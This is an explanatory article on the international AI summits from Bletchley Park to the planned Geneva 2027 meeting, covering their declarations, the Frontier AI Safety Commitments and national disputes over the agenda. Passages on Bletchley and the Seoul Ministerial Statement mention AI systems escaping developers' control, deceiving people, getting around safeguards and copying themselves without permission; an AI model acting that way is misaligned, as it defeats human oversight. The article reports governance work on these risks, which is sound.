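# International AI governance summits and the national governance models promoted at them

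## What are the international AI summits, and who decides what they discuss?

The international AI summits are a series of meetings at which governments, AI companies and researchers discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) will host the sixth in 2028. No treaty created the series, and it has no charter, staff or list of members, so the host largely decides who attends and what they discuss.

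AI governance covers the laws, institutions, company policies and technical rules that determine who builds AI systems, how they test them, what people may use them for and who is liable when something goes wrong. It includes bans on some uses of face recognition, limits on the export of AI chips, and a company's tests for whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Governments differ widely in how much weight they give each of these. A government's governance model is everything it does about AI, including its laws, institutions, industrial policy and export policy. Summits are a useful place for governments to promote their models.

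### Why governments began to meet in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. That same month the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced an AI summit.

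Governments were already discussing AI at the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, but they had no forum for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) attributes the summits' role to this gap. The memo, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a week before the Paris summit, is the fullest account of how the series runs. The organisers of the earlier summits took part in a workshop for it, so it is a good source on procedure, but its judgement that the first two summits were successful is less independent.

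The British government invited companies as well as ministers, partly because a handful of companies built the frontier models and knew most about them. Ministers meeting alone would have lacked information. Companies have attended the summits ever since.

### What a declaration can and cannot do

A summit usually produces a declaration, a short political text that governments endorse. The declaration is not legally binding, and no parliament has to ratify it.

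A treaty fully binds a state only once the state ratifies it; signing shows that the state intends to join. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and Switzerland signed it the next year (Blick, *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen*, 2026). National and European Union laws apply directly to companies and citizens. For example, a regulator can fine a company under the EU's AI Act. Expert committees in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write technical standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Companies follow standards voluntarily unless a law or a customer's contract requires them to.

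However, voluntary summit texts can later influence regulation. At Seoul, AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which nobody can enforce in court. Velasco and colleagues count the commitments from the early summits among the foundations of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Wording that is easy to endorse at a summit may therefore appear in regulatory documents two years later, which helps explain why diplomats fight over it.

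### How the series works without rules

The AI summits began without an institution to organise them, whereas most summits grow out of an existing organisation. For example, governments agreed a UN climate convention, which established a secretariat (a permanent administrative office) that organises the yearly climate conferences.

Velasco and colleagues call the choice of hosts ad hoc, and the Swiss bid is an example. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department covers communications, expressed interest while attending the Paris summit in February 2025. The Swiss Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, then asked two departments to submit a detailed budget by early 2026. According to the Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), the preparations were complete in January 2026, Switzerland had worked closely with India on them, and the final decision would be made at the New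 Delhi summit. At a working session there attended by Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, President Guy Parmelin announced that Switzerland was ready to host. He also named the UAE as host for 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). In effect, a country volunteers early, settles its offer with the current host and makes the announcement at the next summit, without a formal competition like the one cities enter to host the Olympic Games.

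The choice of co-chair follows no fixed pattern either. Britain, the previous host, co-chaired the Seoul summit with South Korea. India co-chaired the Paris summit and then hosted the next one. For the Geneva summit, Parmelin said that Switzerland looked forward to working with the UAE, but he didn't give the UAE's role a title.

The host decides whom to invite. For the ministers' day at Bletchley, the British government invited 27 countries and the European Union. Most accounts include Britain and give the figure as 28 countries plus the EU. The list included the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African states on it. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders met and agreed a separate statement on safety testing. Seoul kept the same guest list and two-level format, with the leaders meeting online. France hosted next and expected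 more than 90 countries. It could triple the size of the meeting because the summits had no membership rule.

Participants in a summit do not have equal influence over its declaration. As at the G7 and the G20, the host's officials normally circulate a draft, collect objections and decide how much to change. "Sherpas", the personal representatives who prepare a summit for a head of government, do much of the negotiating. Velasco and colleagues describe involvement ranging from attending and observing to negotiating the final agreement. The summits have no voting rule to settle disputes. A government that dislikes the declaration can decline to sign it, as the United States and the United Kingdom did at Paris, and the host can publish it without that government's signature.

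This is also why the subject can change from one summit to the next. An AI summit host inherits expectations and some unfinished work, which it may continue or drop, whereas in a treaty process the founding document fixes what the meetings are for and a new chair inherits a backlog of business. Velasco and colleagues write that the main focus of each summit has "largely followed the host country's national priorities". The intervals between summits also vary. They described a summit every six months as current practice, but the gap was about nine months between Seoul and Paris and a year between Paris and New Delhi, and the gap before Geneva is sixteen months.

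One advantage of this loose arrangement is that a president or prime minister who can shape a summit around national interests will put time and prestige into it, and the host's negotiators can use that attention to extract promises from other governments and from companies. Velasco and colleagues make this argument but concede that the personal determination of British and French leaders may explain the same results. The arrangement also weakens continuity between summits, because records and expertise can vanish when a host's team disbands, and no permanent office checks whether anyone kept the promises made at the last meeting.

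The table lists the summits so far. *2027 Geneva AI Summit*, from the online digital policy tracker Digital Watch, gives the New Delhi summit's official title and dates.

| Date | Host | Co-host or co-chair | Official title | Stated theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | None | AI Safety Summit | Risks of frontier AI and cooperation to reduce them |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea (Seoul) | United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
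| 10–11 February 2025 | France (Paris) | India | AI Action Summit | Public-interest AI, future of work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
| 16–20 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | None | India AI Impact Summit 2026 | People, planet and progress |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | Work with the UAE planned; role not specified | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | Bridging Innovation and Trust |
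| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

Only the first summit had "safety" in its title. The word matters less than the guest lists and working groups, but the themes, taken in order, are a fair guide to what each host wanted to discuss.

### Switzerland prepares for Geneva

Geneva is the only summit where outsiders can currently watch the host choose the subject. Its motto, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", covers two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. These seem broad enough to include almost any AI topic, and BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office, adds that the framework should stay open to developments in the field.

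In August 2026 the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. Gianotti, who was director-general of CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, coordinates the preparations, while Rösti's department leads the administrative work. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at around 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute, but the government has ruled out letting them influence the agenda or the political outcome. Blick calls the budget rather modest compared with those of earlier summits.

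Switzerland also mainly wants to invite the ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of state and government, along with representatives of the earlier hosts. Rösti presented this as a way to get "concrete" discussions, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). These ministers will probably know the material better, but they have less authority to commit a whole government on the spot and attract less media coverage, so negotiators will face less pressure than at a leaders' meeting.

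Rösti has said he wants a joint declaration for the UAE summit to develop further a year later. If the two hosts achieve this, it will be a rare case of planning from one summit to the next.

The Swiss government has also sought ideas from outside. At its invitation, the foundation ICT4Peace gathered about 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society in Zurich on 1 April 2026 to discuss what the summit should achieve (Digital Watch, *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit*, 2026). The foundation asked them for proposals that could be implemented and measured (ICT4Peace, 2026). A programme of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" is meant to continue these consultations until the summit.

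The sharper disagreement is between Rösti and members of the Swiss parliament. Rösti wants above all to show AI companies that Switzerland is an attractive place to work, and he favours international regulation only if it stays minimal. In October 2026, members of all six parliamentary groups said in a joint initiative that being a good host was not enough. They called for more resources for the summit and an explicit target, with global AI risks at the centre. Swissinfo covered the initiative in *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*.

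The government replied to the motions in November. It opposed one by Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories, who wanted Switzerland to use Geneva to start a process towards a legally binding agreement on severe risks from especially capable AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the government partly shares the concern. Days later, the government said it was ready to accept other motions, which would have Switzerland work at Geneva for internationally coordinated minimum standards on the extreme risks of the most capable models and support an international network for independent evaluation and verification. cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* notes that the government gave no reasons for accepting them.

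The National Council, the lower house, decides next on the motion, which binds the Swiss government only if both chambers adopt it. Even then, the government would only have to push for standards at Geneva, and every other delegation could refuse them. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament who has campaigned for a more ambitious summit, wrote in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026) that some summits end with a group photograph and few change the course of events. He wants Geneva to be one of those few. For now, a national parliament is setting a good part of the agenda for an international meeting, which is possible only because the host controls the agenda.

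### Other meetings with similar names

AI for Good is the event most easily confused with the Geneva summit. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, launched it in 2017, six years before the Bletchley summit, to showcase practical uses of AI in fields such as health care, disaster response and food security. Switzerland co-hosts it. In 2027 the two events will share a venue, the Palexpo exhibition centre. NDTV (2026) describes them as back-to-back, but the Social Science Research Council's listing, *2027 AI for Good Global Summit*, gives dates of 21 to 25 June, which overlap with both days of the governments' meeting. The organisers have also used names loosely. A slide in ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026) labels the Geneva meeting the "Swiss AI Action Summit", although "AI Action Summit" was France's title for the Paris summit.

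Geneva also hosted the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, a separate meeting open to all UN member states. At that meeting, Rösti announced the dates of the 2027 summit, as Swissinfo reported in *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*.

China always hosts the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai every year since 2018. The conference combines a large trade fair with political meetings at which the Chinese government presents its own proposals for AI governance. It is separate from the similarly named World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a permanent body based in Shanghai whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026.

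Private organisers also call their events AI summits. Forum Global's *The International AI Summit 26*, a one-day conference in Brussels on 2 December 2026, sells sponsorship and admits officials free. Policymakers speak there, but the event has no connection with the series that began at Bletchley.

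## What did the Bletchley and Seoul summits produce?

The summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul produced six main texts. Governments backed five of them, and AI companies alone signed the sixth. The texts had different backers, though news reports often conflate them. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but none of the later government texts. Saudi Arabia and the UAE endorsed the two texts with the widest support, and the other four Gulf states endorsed none.

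| Text | Date | Who backed it | China | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Saudi Arabia, UAE |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and leading AI companies | No | None |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | No | None |
| Seoul Statement of Intent on AI safety science | 21 May 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | No | None |
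| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, and four more in 2025 | One company, and two more in 2025 | Two organisations from the UAE |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Saudi Arabia, UAE |

### What the Bletchley Declaration committed governments to

The Bletchley Declaration mainly describes risk, and it matters because of who accepted it. In the UK government's official text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the United States, China and 26 other countries agreed that "particular safety risks" arise from frontier AI. They also included some narrow (single-task) AI systems that could cause comparable harm.

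The governments warned that people could deliberately misuse a powerful model, or that a model could act against its developers' intentions and escape their control. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also named disinformation. The declaration's strongest phrase is "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and it does not use the word "extinction". A week before the summit, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, had quoted the experts' warning about human extinction while telling the public not to lose sleep over it.

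Much of the declaration has little to do with frontier AI and covers bias, privacy, jobs, health, education and the gap between countries with and without AI. This breadth probably made it easier for countries without frontier developers to sign.

The governments then set themselves two tasks. The first was to identify risks that concerned them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them. The second was to build "respective risk-based policies". "Respective" meant that each country would have its own policy, and the governments added that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws. None of them promised to pass a law, limit the training of models or meet a deadline.

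The governments were just as careful in what they asked of companies. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They listed testing among the ways for a developer to meet its responsibility, but did not ask anyone to submit a model to an outside tester. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, overstates this when it describes the declaration as a call on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing.

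The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This became the International AI Safety Report. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, nearly a year after the summit.

### How China came to be included

Britain had first described the Bletchley summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries", according to a Financial Times report that Today in the Markets reposted. By September 2023 it had invited China, and Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, defended the decision at the UN General Assembly. He said he did not think "meaningful multilateralism" was possible without China.

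Some members of Sunak's own party opposed inviting China. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) recounts that Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider and work with allies instead. Sunak replied in his speech that any serious strategy had to at least try to engage the leading AI powers. He reasoned that if the danger comes from the most capable models, an agreement among allies would not cover the models that other countries build.

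China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. On the first day, the Chinese delegation called for cooperation on AI safety and for more representation of developing countries in AI governance, according to the state news agency Xinhua (*China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*). The declaration contains several lines on inclusion and capacity-building, but the published text does not show which delegation asked for them.

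The second day was more awkward because Britain did not list China among the participants, and Wu appeared in neither the official handshakes nor the group photograph. China's science ministry said the next day that he had attended. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that British officials would not discuss individual countries. Dowden had said beforehand that some sessions were for like-minded countries and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. Wu was also junior to the leaders in the room, so protocol may partly explain why he was left out. China did not back the meeting's agreement on testing, and its ministry declined to say why.

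### The smaller group's statement on testing

Ten countries and the EU supported that agreement: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies present were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

Until then, developers had largely tested their own models. In the chair's statement, published by the UK government as *Safety Testing* (2023), participants agreed that new models should be rigorously assessed before and after release. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in ensuring that people outside the company evaluate its models. Each government would be responsible for models developed in its own country. They planned to invest in testing staff, work towards common methods, and, when safe, share results with countries where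 a model would be available.

In his closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak presented this as a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release, and welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's privileged access to their models. The statement itself is looser. It commits governments more to building the ability to test models than to carrying out any particular test. It does not require companies to hand over models, set a minimum testing period before release, or give governments the power to delay a release.

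Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit to do this work, aiming to be ready for the models due in 2024. The United States announced its own institute. Even some supporters had doubts about relying on goodwill. The UK government's own press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, quotes Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, as saying that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful "without more accountability".

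### Three government texts from Seoul

At Seoul, the leaders met on 21 May 2024 and the ministers met the next day. The leaders' group, which had backed the testing statement at Bletchley, agreed the Seoul Declaration, with a separate Statement of Intent on the science of AI safety as an annex. The ministers agreed a longer text. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes all three texts.

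**The Seoul Declaration** called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". The leaders supported creating AI safety institutes and asked for different countries' rules to be interoperable, so that a company can follow several sets of rules without starting again for each. They also promised to promote "democratic values", a phrase that appears in none of the other five texts. China would have found the phrase difficult to accept, and perhaps Saudi Arabia and the UAE would have too, though all three had accepted references to human rights at Bletchley.

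The leaders "welcome" the OECD's updated AI principles but only "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Diplomats use "note" to acknowledge a document without endorsing it, so the leaders did not back the companies' promises, even though two of the governments had negotiated them.

**The Statement of Intent** covers research. Its backers wanted their institutes to build common evidence and form an international network. It lists possible steps, such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and creating tests together. The list begins with "may include", so a government could take none of these steps and still honour the statement.

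The Ministerial Statement contains the most specific account of risk from either summit. The ministers identified two AI capabilities that could pose severe risks. One is giving meaningful help to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, who want chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, for instance when an AI system deceives people, gets around safeguards, or copies itself and adapts without permission.

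The ministers also addressed thresholds, the points at which a model's risk becomes severe unless somebody reduces it. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds. The ministers' own statement was weaker. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit, so a government could miss that target without breaking an agreement. The rest of the statement covers topics such as low-power chips, access to AI resources for small companies and universities, and education in developing countries.

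According to the UK government, China attended the ministers' meeting in person and took part in the safety discussion, but it is not among the 27 countries listed on the ministers' text. CSIS reports that the organisers invited China only to the ministerial meeting, which accounts for its absence from the two leaders' texts. Neither Britain nor China explained why China is missing from the ministers' text. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing, while Mexico and New Zealand are new, so a country's absence is weak evidence that it disagreed.

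Seoul drew fewer people and less press coverage than Bletchley. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that Seoul's new topics diluted what had made the first summit unusual, but considered the growing number of AI safety institutes a substantive result. By then, Japan, South Korea and Canada had also announced institutes.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, clause by clause

At both summits, governments described what AI developers should do, and on the first day at Seoul, 16 organisations made written commitments of their own. They promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit and to follow eight numbered clauses. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds an unofficial copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

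**Assessing risk (clause I).** Companies will assess the risks of their frontier models throughout a model's life, always before release and "as appropriate" before and during training. The difference matters because, even before release, a thief could steal a finished model and staff may already be using it inside the company. Companies should also consider results from outside testers, as appropriate.

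**Setting thresholds (clause II).** Each company will define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitor how close its models come to that level. It should explain how it chose the level and give specific examples. Governments and other trusted parties should have some input. A company may base its threshold on a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or where it will be used, so two companies can both comply with thresholds that cannot be compared.

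**Responding when a model reaches a threshold (clauses III and IV).** Companies will explain how they plan to keep risks within the limits, such as by changing the model's behaviour or protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which anyone who obtains them can run). They will set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

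Under clauses V and VI, companies will keep investing in better methods of assessment and protection, and will give the people who do this work named roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources.

Under clause VII, companies will report publicly on how they carry out the earlier clauses. They can withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, but they should still share more detail with trusted parties, such as the government of the country where they are headquartered. Other governments get no equivalent access. Clause VIII asks companies to explain how, "if at all", they involve outsiders in judging risks and checking whether the company follows its own framework, so a company that involves no outsiders could comply by saying so.

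The commitments don't specify which details to share, or when. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses this question.

Clause IV shows most clearly that the company itself decides whether to go ahead with a model. Suppose a company has set its threshold at a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a dangerous virus, and its new model reaches that level in tests. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter and estimates the remaining risk. It will then go ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", where "they" means the company. The company has written the threshold, chosen the tests and judged its own safeguards. An outside tester who thinks the filter is too weak can tell the company but cannot stop the release. The company can also change its approach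 later if it explains the change publicly.

The clause still has some force, because journalists, employees and regulators can compare a company's later conduct with the threshold it published. But it works through embarrassment, which deters a company least when a release is worth a great deal of money.

### The companies that signed

Jackson (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, lists the original signatories with their home countries:

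- **United States:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- **Canada:** Cohere
- **Europe:** Mistral AI, from France
- **East Asia:** Naver and Samsung Electronics, from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai, from China
- **Gulf:** G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both from the UAE

MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined them in February 2025, days before the Paris summit. This brought the number of companies to 20.

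The original 16 companies came from only six countries, none of them in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and more than half were American. Britain said the list represented the most significant AI companies in the world, but Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were not on it.

The UAE had not been part of the leaders' group at either summit, but two Abu Dhabi organisations, the technology company G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre, signed the document that dealt most directly with frontier developers. Najwa Aaraj, who heads the institute, said in her statement in Seoul that it would keep releasing its language models openly. Open release makes assessment before deployment far more important, because a developer cannot take back weights that other people have already downloaded. Meta, which also released its models openly at the time, had the same problem.

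### Why begin with promises?

Sunak argued in October 2023 that governments could not write sensible laws for AI before they fully understood it, and he wanted Britain to build up expertise first. At the Seoul summit, Michelle Donelan, his technology secretary, still thought it was too early to legislate. She told the Financial Times that the voluntary agreements from Bletchley had been working, according to *Big AI companies sign safety pledge* (2024).

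Geography was another reason, since no parliament can make rules for developers in California, Beijing and Abu Dhabi at once. A treaty among their governments would have taken years, if it had been possible at all, whereas companies made the commitments just over six months after Bletchley. A Chinese company also joined them, although the Chinese government did not endorse anything at the summit.

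Some supporters saw the commitments as preparation for law. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected them to speed up common standards and help the public judge individual companies. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would lay a foundation for domestic regulation. Both remarks come from the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, a press release that quoted supporters of the commitments. Even there, Bengio said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the voluntary commitments.

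Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was a problem for companies to determine what is dangerous and then choose voluntarily what to do about it. She wanted regulation, and institutions that would set limits on behalf of the people affected. Jackson also quotes Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, who had found no mention of consequences for a company that broke its commitments.

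Sunak had made much the same point when he said that the world should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". His remedy was a government institute that could test the models, but access was voluntary too. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had not yet given the British institute access. When the magazine asked whether voluntary promises were enough given this, a government spokesperson said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

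Bennett was right that the text of clause IV gives the company the final say. The argument for waiting was still reasonable in 2024, when tests for dangerous capabilities were new and a badly drafted law could have locked in the wrong ones. Its weakness was that the British government didn't say at what point it would know enough to legislate. What it could learn in the meantime depended largely on what the companies chose to show it.

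## What changed at the Paris and New Delhi summits?

At Seoul, ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe AI risks ready before the Paris summit. The statement that governments endorsed in Paris on 11 February 2025 contains no thresholds. France and India, which co-chaired the summit, focused most of it on access, jobs, energy and investment. India went further in this direction a year later, and the New Delhi Declaration doesn't contain the word "risk". The number of countries backing each summit's main text rose from 28 at Bletchley to 58 in Paris and 89 after New Delhi.

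### The Paris statement

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation, without a few companies dominating the market
- uses of AI that improve work and support growth
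- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet
- closer international coordination of AI governance

"Safe" is one of seven adjectives in the second priority. Further down, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there, the same noncommittal verb leaders used at Seoul. They promise to keep addressing only one specific danger, AI's effect on the integrity of information. They also reaffirm their support for the United Nations' new global dialogue on AI governance and its new independent scientific panel.

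A working group on governance met for seven months before the summit. It brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier. The group wanted to find points of consensus and map what AI governance needs, from technical standards to safety frameworks. This preparatory work didn't oblige any participant to adopt a rule.

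France and its partners also launched several bodies. The most ambitious was a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, with nine founding members: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. It is meant to support data, compute, audits and training for AI projects that serve the public, and to help existing projects work together. The statement lists financing among the platform's tasks but gives no budget.

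Two other initiatives dealt with energy. The International Energy Agency was to run an observatory on AI's energy use. France, the UN Environment Programme and the ITU led a Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, according to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Governments also backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on the labour market. The French Ministry of Labour's *Engagement (pledge) en faveur d'une IA digne de confiance* (2025) contains a separate pledge on trustworthy AI at work.

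The largest sum announced in Paris was for investment in France, which said it had secured commitments of more than €109 billion over the next few years, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The summit had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. CSIS thinks this size made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract investors.

### Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

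According to CSIS, the United States and the United Kingdom had very different reasons for declining to sign the Paris statement. The United States gave no immediate explanation, Reuters reported, so outsiders have had to infer its reasons from Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit, which warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). The law firm Pinsent Masons called the precise reasons unclear but said that parts of the statement ran against the new administration's direction. Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI only weeks earlier. The statement would not have regulated anyone, so the administration probably objected more to its support for UN processes, gender equality and sustainability.

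A British government spokesperson said the statement had too little practical content on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson told reporters that Britain would sign only initiatives in its national interest. The first objection is fair, since the statement mostly lists priorities and names other forums, but the second could justify refusing almost any text.

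### How many signed in Paris?

The final list of signatories to the Paris declaration has 60 entries: 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. The text on the Canadian government's website (AI Action Summit, 2025) and the French president's release, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (AI Action Summit, 2025), both give this count, though other reports give figures from 58 to 64.

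Another release from the same day, apparently earlier, has 73 entries, including UNESCO, the OECD, several campaign groups and the AI company Hugging Face. It also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, so it names only 57 different states. The changes may have confused reporters. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs, and VOV World (2025), Vietnam's state broadcaster, cites the French president's office for a figure of 61 nations, but neither list adds up to 61.

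China, India and all 27 EU members signed the Paris statement. The UAE was the only Gulf state to sign, as Saudi Arabia, which had backed texts at both earlier summits, did not.

### Seven pillars in New Delhi

The New Delhi summit was far larger than the earlier ones and was open to the public. Attendance estimates range from 300,000 (Brookings, *Sovereignty, safety, and scale*, 2026) to more than 500,000 (The Asia Group, *The Big Picture*, 2026). Brookings, a Washington think tank whose staff took part, described the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference. The Asia Group, a consultancy that advises companies on doing business in the region, was more enthusiastic.

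India organised the work under seven pillars, which it called "chakras". In the AI Impact Summit declaration (2026), governments attached at least one voluntary initiative to each.

| Pillar | Initiative | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Promote access to basic AI resources and support local innovation |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | Help countries copy uses of AI that have worked elsewhere |
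| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note | Share technical tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Connect researchers and pool their AI capabilities |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | Spread methods that help people use AI services |
| Human capital | Principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook | Prepare workers and officials for AI |
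| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | Reduce AI's demands on energy and other resources |

The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in this short declaration, compared with once in the Paris statement. Governments only "take note" of most of the initiatives. They go slightly further on the principles on efficient AI, which they recognise "would guide us" towards better systems. The signatories only took note of the charter as a voluntary and non-binding framework, although The Asia Group describes it as committing nations to expand affordable access to AI. The declaration gives none of these initiatives a budget, a deadline or a named organisation to run it.

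A shared library of working AI projects could still be useful. For example, a health ministry that wants to use AI to screen X-rays could look up what another country bought, how well it worked and what went wrong. But someone would have to collect the cases and keep them current after the Indian team moves on.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

On 19 February, AI companies made two promises called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories named by The Asia Group are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

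First, the companies will study how people use their AI systems and publish anonymous, aggregated findings by the Geneva summit. India's technology ministry wants this evidence to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. Second, the companies will improve how they test AI systems in different languages and cultures. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme in which developers disclose how they manage their systems.

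Both promises address real gaps, since governments have little data of their own on who uses AI and for what, and a model that works well in English may fail in Amharic or Tamil. Testing in more languages can also reveal safety problems, such as a model that refuses a dangerous request in one language and answers it in another. But the companies give up little by making these promises, because they decide which usage figures to release, and better performance in more languages also brings them customers.

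The New Delhi commitments have no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model if its risks are too high, but they did not cancel that promise. All seven foreign companies named had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024, so in principle they are now bound by both sets of commitments.

Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that people in the corridors of the New Delhi summit had discussed risks ranging from child safety to loss of control with great urgency, but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive, telling the magazine he hoped the commitments would begin a process leading to binding agreements (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

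### How much of the investment was new?

The investment pledges were much larger than anything governments offered. Several of them repeated earlier plans.

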